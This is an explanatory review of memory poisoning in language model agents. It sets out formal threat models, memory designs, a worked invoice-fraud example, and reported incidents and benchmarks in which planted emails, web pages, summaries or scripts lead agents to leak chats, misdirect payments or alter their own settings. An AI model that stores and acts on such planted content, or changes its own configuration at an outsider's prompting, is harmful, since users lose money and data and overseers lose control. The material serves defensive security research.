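# Formal threat models for memory poisoning in language model agents

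## Agent memory, memory poisoning and the parts of a threat model

A language model agent is a large language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email, run a search or make a payment as well as answer a question. Ordinary software passes the model a request, carries out the tool call the model returns, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task ends. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is text the agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. Memory poisoning is an attack in which someone causes the agent to store or retrieve memory that later serves the attacker's goal.

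On its own, a model keeps nothing between sessions and can work only from what fits into its context window, the text it can process at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debugging assistant with no memory that works out the same directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Memory also lowers costs, because an agent that has it does not need to be fed the same background each time (*Is Agent Memory a Database?*, 2026). On MemoryArena, a set of linked tasks spread over several sessions, Du reports that replacing an agent's active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Switching memory off would end memory poisoning, but few developers will want to give up these benefits.

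### An invoice and a changed bank account

Suppose a small company has an agent that pays its invoices. The agent reads an email saying that a supplier, Harlow Paper, has moved to a new bank account. Nothing is due that day, so the agent stores a one-line note with the new account number, and the session ends. Three weeks later, a clerk asks the agent to pay Harlow's latest invoice. The agent retrieves the note and sends the money to the account in it, so if a fraudster wrote the email, the fraudster receives the payment.

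The stored note contains no command or odd wording, and it would be correct and useful if Harlow really had changed banks. By the time the money moves, the email has long since left the context window, and the clerk's request is innocent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, opens with a similar case, in which an email tells the agent to forward outgoing invoices to an outside address and presents this as the user's own preference. With memory, the agent may leak every later invoice rather than just one.

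### How an entry gets from one session to another

Yang and colleagues describe memory with two operations. Let M be the state of the memory before a session, x the user's request and τ the complete record of the session, which includes the results of tool calls. Then

- retrieval at the start of the session gives c = ρ(M, x), and the software places c in the context next to the request;
- writing at the end of the session gives M′ = U(M, τ), and M′ is the memory with which the next session begins.

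The problem is that τ contains both the clerk's typed request and the stranger's email, and U draws on all of it.

In real systems, U combines several operations. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a formation step, which turns the raw material of a session into candidate entries, and an evolution step, which merges the candidates into the existing store, resolves conflicts and discards what looks useless. An entry can therefore change after the agent has stored it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels by what triggers a write. An explicit instruction may tell the agent to save something. The developer's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The software may condense a long session into memory when the context fills, a step known as compaction. Or the agent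 may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Someone dictates the content only in the first channel, and the model chooses what to store in the other three.

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process more finely, adding storage, sharing between agents, and forgetting, which matters when someone tries to remove poisoned entries.

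### The main designs

The simplest design keeps the raw log. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, documents a store for agents that keeps the conversation history intact and lets the agent search its full text. In the invoice case, the log would still contain the original email, including the sender's address, and anyone who checked could find it.

Other systems store facts that a model has extracted. In Mem0, an open-source memory layer, a language model reads the newest pair of messages together with a running summary and the ten messages before them, and lists the facts worth keeping. As Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe it, the system then fetches the ten stored memories most similar to each new fact, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an old entry, delete a contradicted one or do nothing. This keeps the store short and consistent,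 at a price. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, objects that such updates are destructive: the new value replaces the old one and the history of the correction disappears. For the invoice agent this would mean that Harlow's genuine account number is gone, so that three weeks later there is nothing left to contradict the false one. (The objection fits the basic version of Mem0. A variant that stores facts as a graph marks outdated relationships as invalid and keeps them.)

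A retriever usually finds "similar" entries by vector search. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the request "pay Harlow Paper" has the embedding (3, 4), a note about Harlow's bank account has (4, 3), and a note about the office party has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The request's similarity to the bank account note is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the party note is (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0. A retriever that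 returns the closest entry therefore returns the bank account note, regardless of who supplied it or whether it is true.

Agents usually handle a full context window by summarizing older turns. An early system, *MemGPT* (2023), instead borrowed the idea of memory tiers from operating systems and moved text in and out of the window as needed. Du warns that repeated summarizing causes drift. After a week, an agent handling 50 interactions a day will have put 350 turns through at least three rounds of summary, and rare but important details tend to be lost. One such detail might be that a claim came from an unverified email. Dash and colleagues note that compaction instructions typically do not ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. A summary can therefore make untrusted content look trusted simply by restating it.

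Some agents keep their notes as plain files. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes notes for itself and loads the start of an index file (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) into every session. It reads the longer notes only on demand. A line in the loaded part of the index passes the retrieve stage every time, even if it has no similarity to the request.

Several agents can also share a memory store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, and per-user stores that they can also change. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from. A single bad entry can do more harm in a shared store, because every agent that reads the store may retrieve it.

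Consumer products use several of these designs at once. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can personalise responses using past chats, separately saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

### Two neighbouring attacks

In a prompt injection attack, text inside a document, web page or message causes the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Memory poisoning often starts with a prompt injection. Ordinary injection works within a single session and, as Dash and colleagues put it, needs its payload in the active context each time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. A monitor that inspects sessions one at a time may therefore miss an attack that spans an inbox check in the first week and a payment in the fourth, because each session looks routine on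 its own.

Measurements support this distinction. In one of the configurations that Yang and colleagues tested, an agent using Mem0 carried out the attacker's objective in about 10% of runs during the session where it encountered the poisoned text. In about 40% of runs, it did so in at least one later session. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later sessions gave the attack more chances, but they do show that resisting the attack at first is poor evidence that the agent will resist it later.

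Poisoning of training data also has a delayed effect, but it changes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. In memory poisoning, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes, the dormant state is in memory and the model itself is unchanged. The attacker needs no access to training, and the victim is whoever uses the poisoned store. Memory entries are usually readable text with a time of writing, so a defender can in principle label, quarantine or delete them one by one. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for one harmful thing a model learned in training, which is spread across billions of parameters.

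Memory poisoning is more closely related to the poisoning of a document collection that a model searches for answers. The engineering is much the same, and Hu and colleagues admit that the boundary has blurred. Traditionally, though, someone else maintains such a collection, while an agent's memory grows out of its own activity. An outsider who influences that activity can therefore get the agent to write the poisoned entries itself.

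### What a threat model has to state

Nobody could prove or refute the statement "The invoice agent is secure against memory poisoning" as it stands. A formal threat model specifies five things so that the statement can be proved or refuted. For the invoice agent, they might read as follows.

1. **System.** The agent, its memory store, the component that summarises sessions into entries, the retriever, and the payment tool.
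2. **Attacker's powers.** The attacker can send emails that the agent will read. The attacker cannot read or edit the store, cannot pose as the clerk, and is absent when the payment takes place.
3. **Attacker's goal.** A transfer to an account that the attacker controls.
4. **Protected property.** The payment tool never receives an account number unless the clerk typed it or confirmed that exact number.
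5. **Assumptions.** The software really enforces this check, and the confirmation screen displays the number that the tool will use.

The attacker's powers listed here are close to those in the research literature. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who plants content in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs and has no access to the memory store, the developer's instructions or the user's channel. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assume much the same. Yang and colleagues allow their attacker only one piece of text, added once to one tool result.

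If any of the five parts is missing, the claim is empty, though not always for the same reason. If the system is unspecified, for example, a developer can prove that no unconfirmed account number can leave the vector store, even though the product also keeps a compaction summary that lets the number through. Even without such a gap, results for one design do not carry over to another. When Yang and colleagues gave five memory systems the same kind of poisoned text, one that searches session notes returned it in about 90% of later sessions, and one that returns facts from a graph did so in 33%.

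Leaving out the attacker's powers causes a similar problem. "An attacker who sends one email" could be a stranger with a lookalike domain or someone who has broken into Harlow's real mailbox. A rule that accepts account changes only from Harlow's known address stops the first but not the second. The powers a threat model excludes matter as much as those it includes. Dash and colleagues exclude stores that several users share, so their findings don't show what a malicious user could do to the others.

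Some theorems hold whatever the attacker wants, so once the property is stated, they don't need a goal as well. A measurement does, because the goal defines what counts as a successful attack. For example, a rival who wants Harlow to go unpaid might plant a note saying that the firm is under investigation for fraud. If the agent then refuses Harlow's invoice, the attack has succeeded, but a test that counts only misdirected transfers would still give the defence a perfect score.

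The protected property in the list above concerns what the clerk did, which a program can check. No software that sees only the email can guarantee that "the store never contains a false account number", because whether a number is false depends on where Harlow banks. Researchers disagree about what should count as corrupted memory, and a defence can satisfy one definition while failing another.

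Unstated assumptions are the easiest to miss. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), whose memory system resembles the confirmation rule above, lists and numbers its assumptions. One is that a person who accepts a displayed value intends that exact value for that tool. The paper uses "trusted" to describe where a value came from and who authorised it, not whether it is correct. If the clerk accepts the fraudster's number after only a glance, the property holds and the company still loses its money. A reader who knows the assumption can see that someone should telephone Harlow before the clerk accepts the number.

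### Measured rates and proved bounds

Claims about defences come with two kinds of number. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal, and it has no meaning until one knows at which stage the experimenters counted. The stages multiply:

P(act) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given write) × P(act, given write and retrieve).

In tests by Yang and colleagues, an agent using the note-based memory A-MEM stored some form of the basic, unrefined poison in 99% of runs. The text came back in 90% of later sessions, and the agent carried out the attacker's objective in 23% of those, or about 21% of all later sessions. Both the 99% storage rate and the 21% rate of carrying out the objective accurately describe the same experiment.

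Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds, and let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. An experiment estimates s(a) for a few attacks in A, so apart from sampling error, its highest estimate is a lower bound on the worst-case success probability. A certificate, or proved bound, establishes that s(a) ≤ ε for every a in A, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so ε is an upper bound on that probability.

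The attack success rate measured in a test is a lower bound on the worst case, and can be far below it. When Yang and colleagues used an automated process to refine the poisoned text for each memory system, the share of runs in which the attack worked in at least one later session rose from 17% to 51% on Letta, which keeps memory in tiers. The defender's software was the same in both tests, so anyone who had taken 17% as an upper limit would have been wrong by a factor of three. Even if none of 100 independent trials succeeds, the true success rate of the tested attacks could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and other attacks could succeed more often.

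Jiang and colleagues report both a benchmark result and a proof for one system. On a benchmark of dormant attacks, they observed no successes when a language model did the confirming. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no value reaches a sensitive tool unless the user typed it or accepted it for that tool. The theorem covers every attack in their formal model but gives no success rate, because it leaves open how often a person or a language model will accept something harmful. The benchmark provides evidence on how often a language model will do so, but only for the attacks it includes. They also point out that a proof about a formal model does not show that the deployed software implements the model faithfully, so a system with a proof still needs testing.

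## What incidents in deployed products show about attackers

The attacker in the invoice example can only send email. Reports about deployed products help show whether that assumption is realistic. In most of these reports, a security researcher played the attacker, and only a few describe attempts by someone with a real motive.

### Attempts found in the wild

The best evidence concerns advertising. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. On 10 February 2026 they reported about 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, intended to plant a promotional memory. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or in an email, and the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page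 and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the memory may bias its advice toward the company weeks later, when the user asks which supplier to choose.

Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Several were health or finance sites, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools had reduced the work to installing a plugin. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant defends against these attacks by filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content and letting users view and delete memories. It also says that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the memory or whether any recommendation changed.

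A more hostile case came to light in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the firm Forever Security found a file of instructions for coding agents on a customer's computer. The instructions were meant to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install a malicious software package, and Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers suspect a browser saved it from a compromised website. The researchers also say the vendors have nothing to patch, because agents follow such files by design.

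Whether this was memory poisoning is debatable, because developers, not agents, normally write these instruction files. In Forever's tests, however, Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, and every later session ran the attacker's command. The agent had stored something that served the attacker later, though as configuration rather than as a note.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). This is consistent with the public record if "attackers" means criminals, but marketers had by then been trying the technique for at least nine months.

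### Demonstrations on real products

SpAIware, an attack from 2024, is an early example of a vendor fixing an attack's effect while leaving its route into memory open. The security researcher Johann Rehberger describes it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack starts when a user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document, and text in it causes ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the ChatGPT app for macOS sends everything the user types, and every reply, to the attacker's server, including in new chats.

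The attack combined two weaknesses that Rehberger had reported separately. In April 2023 he told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak data through the images it loaded, and OpenAI fixed this in December, but only in the web version. In May 2024 he reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and in September OpenAI closed the leak in the macOS app. That fix was enough if the protected property is that chats do not reach the attacker by this channel, but not if it is that untrusted pages cannot write to memory, because websites still could. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later demonstration in which researchers used a shared file to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, then used those instructions to leak data.

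ChatGPT saved the SpAIware memory by calling a tool. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *When AI Remembers Too Much* that an attack can work without such a call. The team built a travel-booking chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The user gives the chatbot the address of a malicious web page. When the session ends, a language model summarises the conversation, including the text of the page, and the attacker's instructions end up in the summary. Bedrock then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions, which models tend to weigh more heavily than a user's request. When the user books a trip days later, the booking goes through as normal, but the agent silently sends the details to the attacker.

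Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent this attack by switching on Guardrails, its optional filter for prompt attacks, which Unit 42 had left off. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock has no vulnerability and that the built-in protections can stop this attack. The demonstration therefore shows only that the attack can work against a minimally protected agent. Unit 42 gave no success rate and did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter.

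In Cisco's MemoryTrap attack, code from an installed package wrote the poisoned entries, not the agent. Cisco describes a developer who asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded code repository. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the developer approves. Installing a package can run code, and this package's code overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting to add the attacker's text to every prompt, and it switched memory back on if the user had turned it off. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an API key (the secret that gives a program access to an online service), it recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code and gave no warning.

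Anthropic had fixed part of the problem by April 2026, when Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) described the method as disclosed and fixed. Claude Code 2.1.50 no longer puts user memories in the system prompt, so a poisoned memory carries less authority. Anthropic did not try to stop scripts from editing the files. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, and therefore any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

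Two other findings also involve direct access to a store. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* summarises work that Unit 42 published in April 2026 on a newer Amazon service, Bedrock AgentCore. The service's starter toolkit created permissions so broad that any agent in an account could read and poison every other agent's memory. Amazon replied that these automatic permissions were never meant for production systems.

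The more recent finding is from 12 November 2026. In Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026), the security company Darktrace describes a laboratory test in which its researchers took over a developer's machine and stole an API key. They used the key to leave jobs for Claude Code in a memory store and collect the results. This is closer to remote control than to deception, since the researchers had launched the agents themselves, but it shows that a stolen key can be enough to write to a store. Darktrace has not seen the technique used in real attacks.

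Some warnings are based on weaker evidence. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented an analysis published by the security company Forcepoint in August 2026 as new research showing that agents can be duped. The analysis, Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, describes a travel assistant that reads hidden text on a web page, stores a fake support contact and recommends it a month later. Faizan labels the example a concept, and the accompanying program contains no language model. The program picks out phrases with fixed text patterns, and its "vulnerable agent" repeats whatever was stored because it is coded to do so. The example explains the idea clearly but is not evidence about any product.

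Faizan also proposes scoring each memory for risk before the agent stores it. For example, a contradiction with an existing memory adds 40 points, and a change to a sensitive category such as banking details adds 20. Harlow Paper's new account number would get those 60 points whether the change was fraudulent or real. The software can use the score to determine when to ask a person, but those two signals can't show which account number is right.

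### What the attacker controls and wants

The cases differ most in what the attacker must control and in how the entry gets written.

| Case | What the attacker controls | What writes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation poisoning | A link that the user clicks | The assistant, apparently at the user's request |
| SpAIware | A web page or document | The assistant, by calling its memory tool |
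| Unit 42's travel chatbot | A web page | The model that summarises the session |
| MemoryTrap | A package that the user installs | A script outside the agent |
| AgentCore permissions | One agent in the account | That agent, in another agent's memory |
| Darktrace's test | A developer's machine and API key | The attacker, directly |

SpAIware and the travel chatbot support researchers' usual assumption that the attacker controls only content the agent reads. Microsoft's cases are harder to fit, because Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the user's channel, but a prefilled link puts the company's words in the box where the user types. Separating the user's instructions from outside content does not obviously help, because the company's request arrives as a user instruction. The confirmation rule for the invoice agent has the same weakness. If the agent accepts prefilled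 links, a fraudster could supply the account number in a link, and the software might record it as the clerk's. The threat model must therefore also assume that the clerk actually typed whatever the software records as the clerk's input.

Anthropic and Cisco disagree about whether to trust the script in MemoryTrap, and no experiment can settle the question. Under Anthropic's assumption that scripts running as the user are trusted, the script did nothing it was not entitled to do. Cisco treats the same script as the attacker. Either assumption can support a sound guarantee, but the guarantees differ. A filter that inspects everything the agent asks to save would miss the MemoryTrap entries, because the script wrote them without going through the agent. Coding agents routinely install packages, so a developer who relies on such a filter should state prominently that it does not cover writes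 made by scripts.

The attacker's goal may also be milder than theft. The companies in Microsoft's report wanted assistants to mention them favourably. This requires no payment, leaked data or unusual tool call, so a rule that guards the payment tool would not detect it. Some of the claims the companies tried to plant may even be true. To cover this attacker, the protected property has to concern the agent's advice. For instance, it might require the agent to recommend the same supplier whether or not the user once clicked a company's button. The party that gains may also be different from the one that planted the memory. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comments and forums, so an assistant that has learned to trust the site may also give weight to what a stranger posts there.

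The number of victims depends on who shares the store. Unit 42 gave each user of its travel chatbot a separate memory, so the attack could reach only the person who had supplied the link. AgentCore's default permissions removed that kind of separation between agents. Cisco researcher Idan Habler warned in his interview with Help Net Security that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents, which handle parts of a task for a main agent. A threat model therefore has to state who can write to each store and who reads from it.

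### What the reports leave unknown

Nobody can estimate from these reports how common memory poisoning is. Microsoft does not say how many links it examined, and it would not have counted a button on a website if nobody emailed the link. Its 50 prompts are a minimum count of attempts in one channel. The demonstrations are a selected sample, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Laboratory studies measure success rates, but The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) notes that in one study from July 2026, each run began with the malicious email already past any spam filter.

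Undetected cases are the largest gap in the incident record. Microsoft could find the promotional prompts because the request to remember is written in the link. The email about Harlow's bank account has no such marker, and if the agent paid the fraudster, the company might well record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never look at the agent's memory. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

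### OWASP's category

Security teams often organise such cases with lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agentic applications, a practical guide developed with more than 100 experts. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory and Context Poisoning". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises this as attackers poisoning document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger risky behaviour across sessions or agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry who also worked on MemoryTrap says the core issue is that the agent carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it.

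PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists several patterns under one heading, including contexts shared between users and slow drift caused by many small corruptions. The security organisation MITRE has a similar category, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers both stored memories and earlier messages in a single conversation, so it too is wider than memory poisoning as defined here.

This breadth makes ASI06 useful as a checklist, because a developer who follows it will examine summaries and shared stores as well as saved notes. But ASI06 does not specify the attacker's powers or the property to be protected, and it covers both a marketer with a link and a script that can rewrite every memory file on a machine. A filter on incoming web pages might stop the attack on Unit 42's chatbot but would not stop MemoryTrap. A vendor could truthfully say that the filter "addresses ASI06", and a customer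 would still not know which of the two attacks it stops.

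## What attack experiments show about access, timing and success

Incident reports show how attackers can get into an agent's memory, but they rarely give a success rate. Researchers can measure one in an experiment by choosing the attacker's access, running the attack many times and counting how often it works. Early experiments gave the attacker far more access than the invoice fraudster has, but by 2026 researchers were reporting similar success rates for attackers who could only send an email.

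### Writing entries directly into the store

*AgentPoison* (2024) assumes an attacker who can add entries to an agent's memory or document store. The attacker also tunes a short string of text, the trigger, so that the retriever returns the planted entries for any query containing it. The tests covered a driving agent with 20 planted entries, a question-answering agent with four and a health-record agent with two. All three ran on older models, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) puts AgentPoison's success rate at over 80%, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

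The write stage is assumed to succeed here, so the 80% is not evidence that an agent would save poisoned text by itself. The attacker also needs the ability to get the trigger into the victim's query, a requirement that is easy to overlook. The invoice fraudster would have to edit the memory store and also get an odd string of characters into the clerk's request.

In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) found that the retriever returned a planted entry for 25% of ordinary test queries and for 100% once the trigger was added. Gowda regards 100% as the faithful measurement because AgentPoison's procedure specifies triggered queries and earlier reproductions had left the trigger out. Both figures are sound, but 25% applies to an attacker who can only write to the store, while 100% applies to one who can also alter the victim's query.

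Gowda also checked whether the agent acts on what it retrieves. A projection from the original paper put this rate at 68%, but GPT-4o-mini took the attacker's action in only 20% of cases when it answered in text and 48% when it had tools to call. When the entries went through Mem0, a realistic write stage, its language model reworded them and the retriever no longer returned any of them.

### Asking questions of a shared agent

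The MINJA attack (Dong and colleagues, 2025) needs no write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared by many people. The attacker's queries lead the agent to produce a misleading record and store it as an example of finished work. When someone else asks a related question, the agent retrieves the record and follows it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original tests, injection succeeded more than 95% of the time and the attacker reached the goal in over 70% of trials on most datasets.

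Sunil and colleagues considered those conditions idealised, mainly because the memory held so little at the start. In January 2026 they reported new tests on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The attacker wanted requests about one patient to return another patient's data. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, each with two attack queries. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six legitimate entries, only two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the number of attack queries made no significant difference.

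The attack failed for a different reason on each model. On GPT-4o-mini, the paper's "injection success" measure fell from 100% to 27% because the retriever selected legitimate entries over poisoned ones. Despite its name, this measure evidently depends on retrieval as well as writing. On Llama, injection success stayed close to 100%, but the model followed the correct examples instead of the poisoned ones.

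This is a small study, with one pair of patients and a retriever that compares texts character by character. It shows that testing on an empty memory makes the attack look more effective, but it doesn't show how much protection a full memory gives. In Gowda's simulation of MINJA, the retriever returned a poisoned entry for 14% of queries when a store of 1,000 entries covered varied subjects, and for 58% when the entries were more alike. The protection therefore depends on the subjects of the legitimate entries as well as their number.

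### Sending something the agent will read

In three studies from 2026, the attacker has only the invoice fraudster's kind of access. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning on 700 cases built from 15 sources of documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. In each case, they tried to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. When the model itself selected what to save, the six models tested stored between 64% and 99.8% of false memories about preferences and beliefs. For memories meant to change what an agent does, the share stored ranged from 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% on GPT-5.4.

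Whether a stored memory did harm depended heavily on the user's next request. If the request was on a related subject, the agent retrieved the memory in 90% to 98% of cases, and the model then used it in 42% to 89%. If the subject was unrelated, the agent retrieved the memory in 3% to 18% of cases, and even then the model used it in at most 17%.

The researchers also tried attacks by hand on live products, and both ChatGPT and Claude stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This is consistent with the 6.5% for Claude Sonnet because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded. The test shows that attacks that worked in the laboratory also work on the products, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

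Piet and colleagues tested an email assistant that can read an inbox and send mail. The attacker sends one email, and the attack succeeds only if the assistant later emails the attacker the user's personal details, which concern finance, health, law, tax or identity. For each of these five topics and each memory design, an automated search refined the email on one training case, and the researchers then tested it on four cases the search had not used. Each design therefore had only 20 distinct test cases.

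| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% |
| List of saved notes | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Vector search over past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent history kept in context | 100% | 60% |

These are end-to-end attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions. The row without memory confirms that the attack worked through memory. The memory design that keeps a list of saved notes looks safe on GPT-5-mini and unsafe on Gemini, so each rate should be reported with both the memory design and the model.

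Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, placed agents in a simulated office. Each of five memory systems first processed a working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, so the poisoned entry had to compete with legitimate ones. The attacker then sent one email or calendar invitation. Across 16 scenarios and four models, the systems stored the poison in about 98% of runs. The average activation rate, which measures how often the poison changed what the agent did, was about 60%.

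Some of the lower activation rates did not indicate safety. MemoryOS running on Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 42%, but this pairing often struggled to carry out the user's task at all. ExpeL, which stores past attempts as examples, had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63%, but a standard prompt injection worked on it 92% of the time.

An agent that can look up the truth is harder to mislead. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The attacker learned to get its entries stored and retrieved, but the agent often saw the false value and still gave the correct one from its tools. The invoice agent lacks this protection because it has no tool for looking up Harlow Paper's bank.

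### How the entry gets in, and when it becomes harmful

The attacks so far differ in access, but attackers with the same access can exploit different weaknesses. Dash and colleagues link their four write channels (explicit instructions, standing instructions, compaction, and turning finished tasks into procedures) to nine vulnerabilities.

Two of these lie in the model. It cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and it loses track of which source a claim came from. Two more lie in the developer's instructions, which may be vague about what to save and may not ask for untrusted content to be left out of summaries. The other five are in the surrounding software:

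- Nothing checks an entry before the software stores it.
- Trusted and untrusted text share one context.
- Outside content can influence when compaction happens.
- Nothing checks a new procedure before the agent saves it.
- An agent that revises its own procedures may build on a poisoned one.

Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these vulnerabilities. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. They ran it on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of cases in which the agent stored the poison. The second is the share in which the agent also acted on the poison later, calculated here by multiplying the two rates they report.

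| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to save something | 18%, 8% | 43%, 37% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that depends on the user's reply | 68%, 9% | 76%, 70% |
| Compaction poisoning | A claim that a summary treats as important | 45%, 5% | 85%, 59% |
| Fact injection | A false fact of the kind the agent saves | 8%, 0.5% | 65%, 27% |
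| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 32%, 4% | 73%, 26% |
| Poisoned procedure | A task with a harmful step, which the agent saves as a procedure | Not applicable | 58%, 36% |

The paper's headline attack success rate, about 50% over both agents, counts only writes to memory. Averaged over the attack classes, attacks both wrote to memory and led to the attacker's intended action in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent decides to, which helps explain the difference. On OpenClaw, conditional commands were written to memory almost four times as often as explicit ones but led to the intended action about equally often.

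The benchmark is limited because it uses only one model and, in the email, chat and web cases, delivers the poisoned text as a block labelled as untrusted rather than through a real tool call.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by when an entry becomes harmful. At level 1, a single entry is harmful as soon as the agent stores it, such as a note giving a false account number for Harlow. At level 2, the harm comes from several entries together. One note might say that Harlow uses a separate account for large orders, and another might give the number of "the large-orders account". Each is plausible alone, and the agent goes wrong only when it retrieves both. At level 3, the entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-year accounts.

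Across 1,227 cases and ten open and closed models, the attacks on agents without defences produced the attacker's intended response in an average of 45% of level 1 cases, 52% at level 2 and 77% at level 3. The overall rate varied little between models, from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-5. Without poison, accuracy on the same tasks averaged 94%. When the researchers removed the poisoned entries from what the agent retrieved, around nine in ten of the corrupted responses they examined became correct again, which is good evidence that the entries caused the errors.

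The levels rank attacks by how hard they are to catch by checking each entry as it arrives. They are less informative about how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use. The level 3 tests always supply the situation that activates the entry, so the 77% doesn't account for the chance that this situation never comes up.

### Multiplying the stages

Pulipaka and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 show how much an attack's success rate can depend on which stage is measured and what the user asks next. The model stored 97% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions. When the user's next request was on a related subject, the agent retrieved the memory in 98% of cases and acted on it in 83% of those. Multiplying the write, retrieve and act rates gives an overall success rate of about 79% (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83). For unrelated requests, the overall rate is about 1.8% (0.97 × 0.13 × 0.14).

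Even the 79% is an estimate. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately so that models which stored few false memories would still provide enough cases for the later tests. When they combined the stages for related requests, success on agent actions ranged from 3% to 66% across the six models, all below 79%. Multiplying rates measured on different cases may not give the true overall success rate. For example, agents may be least likely to act on the memories that are easiest to plant.

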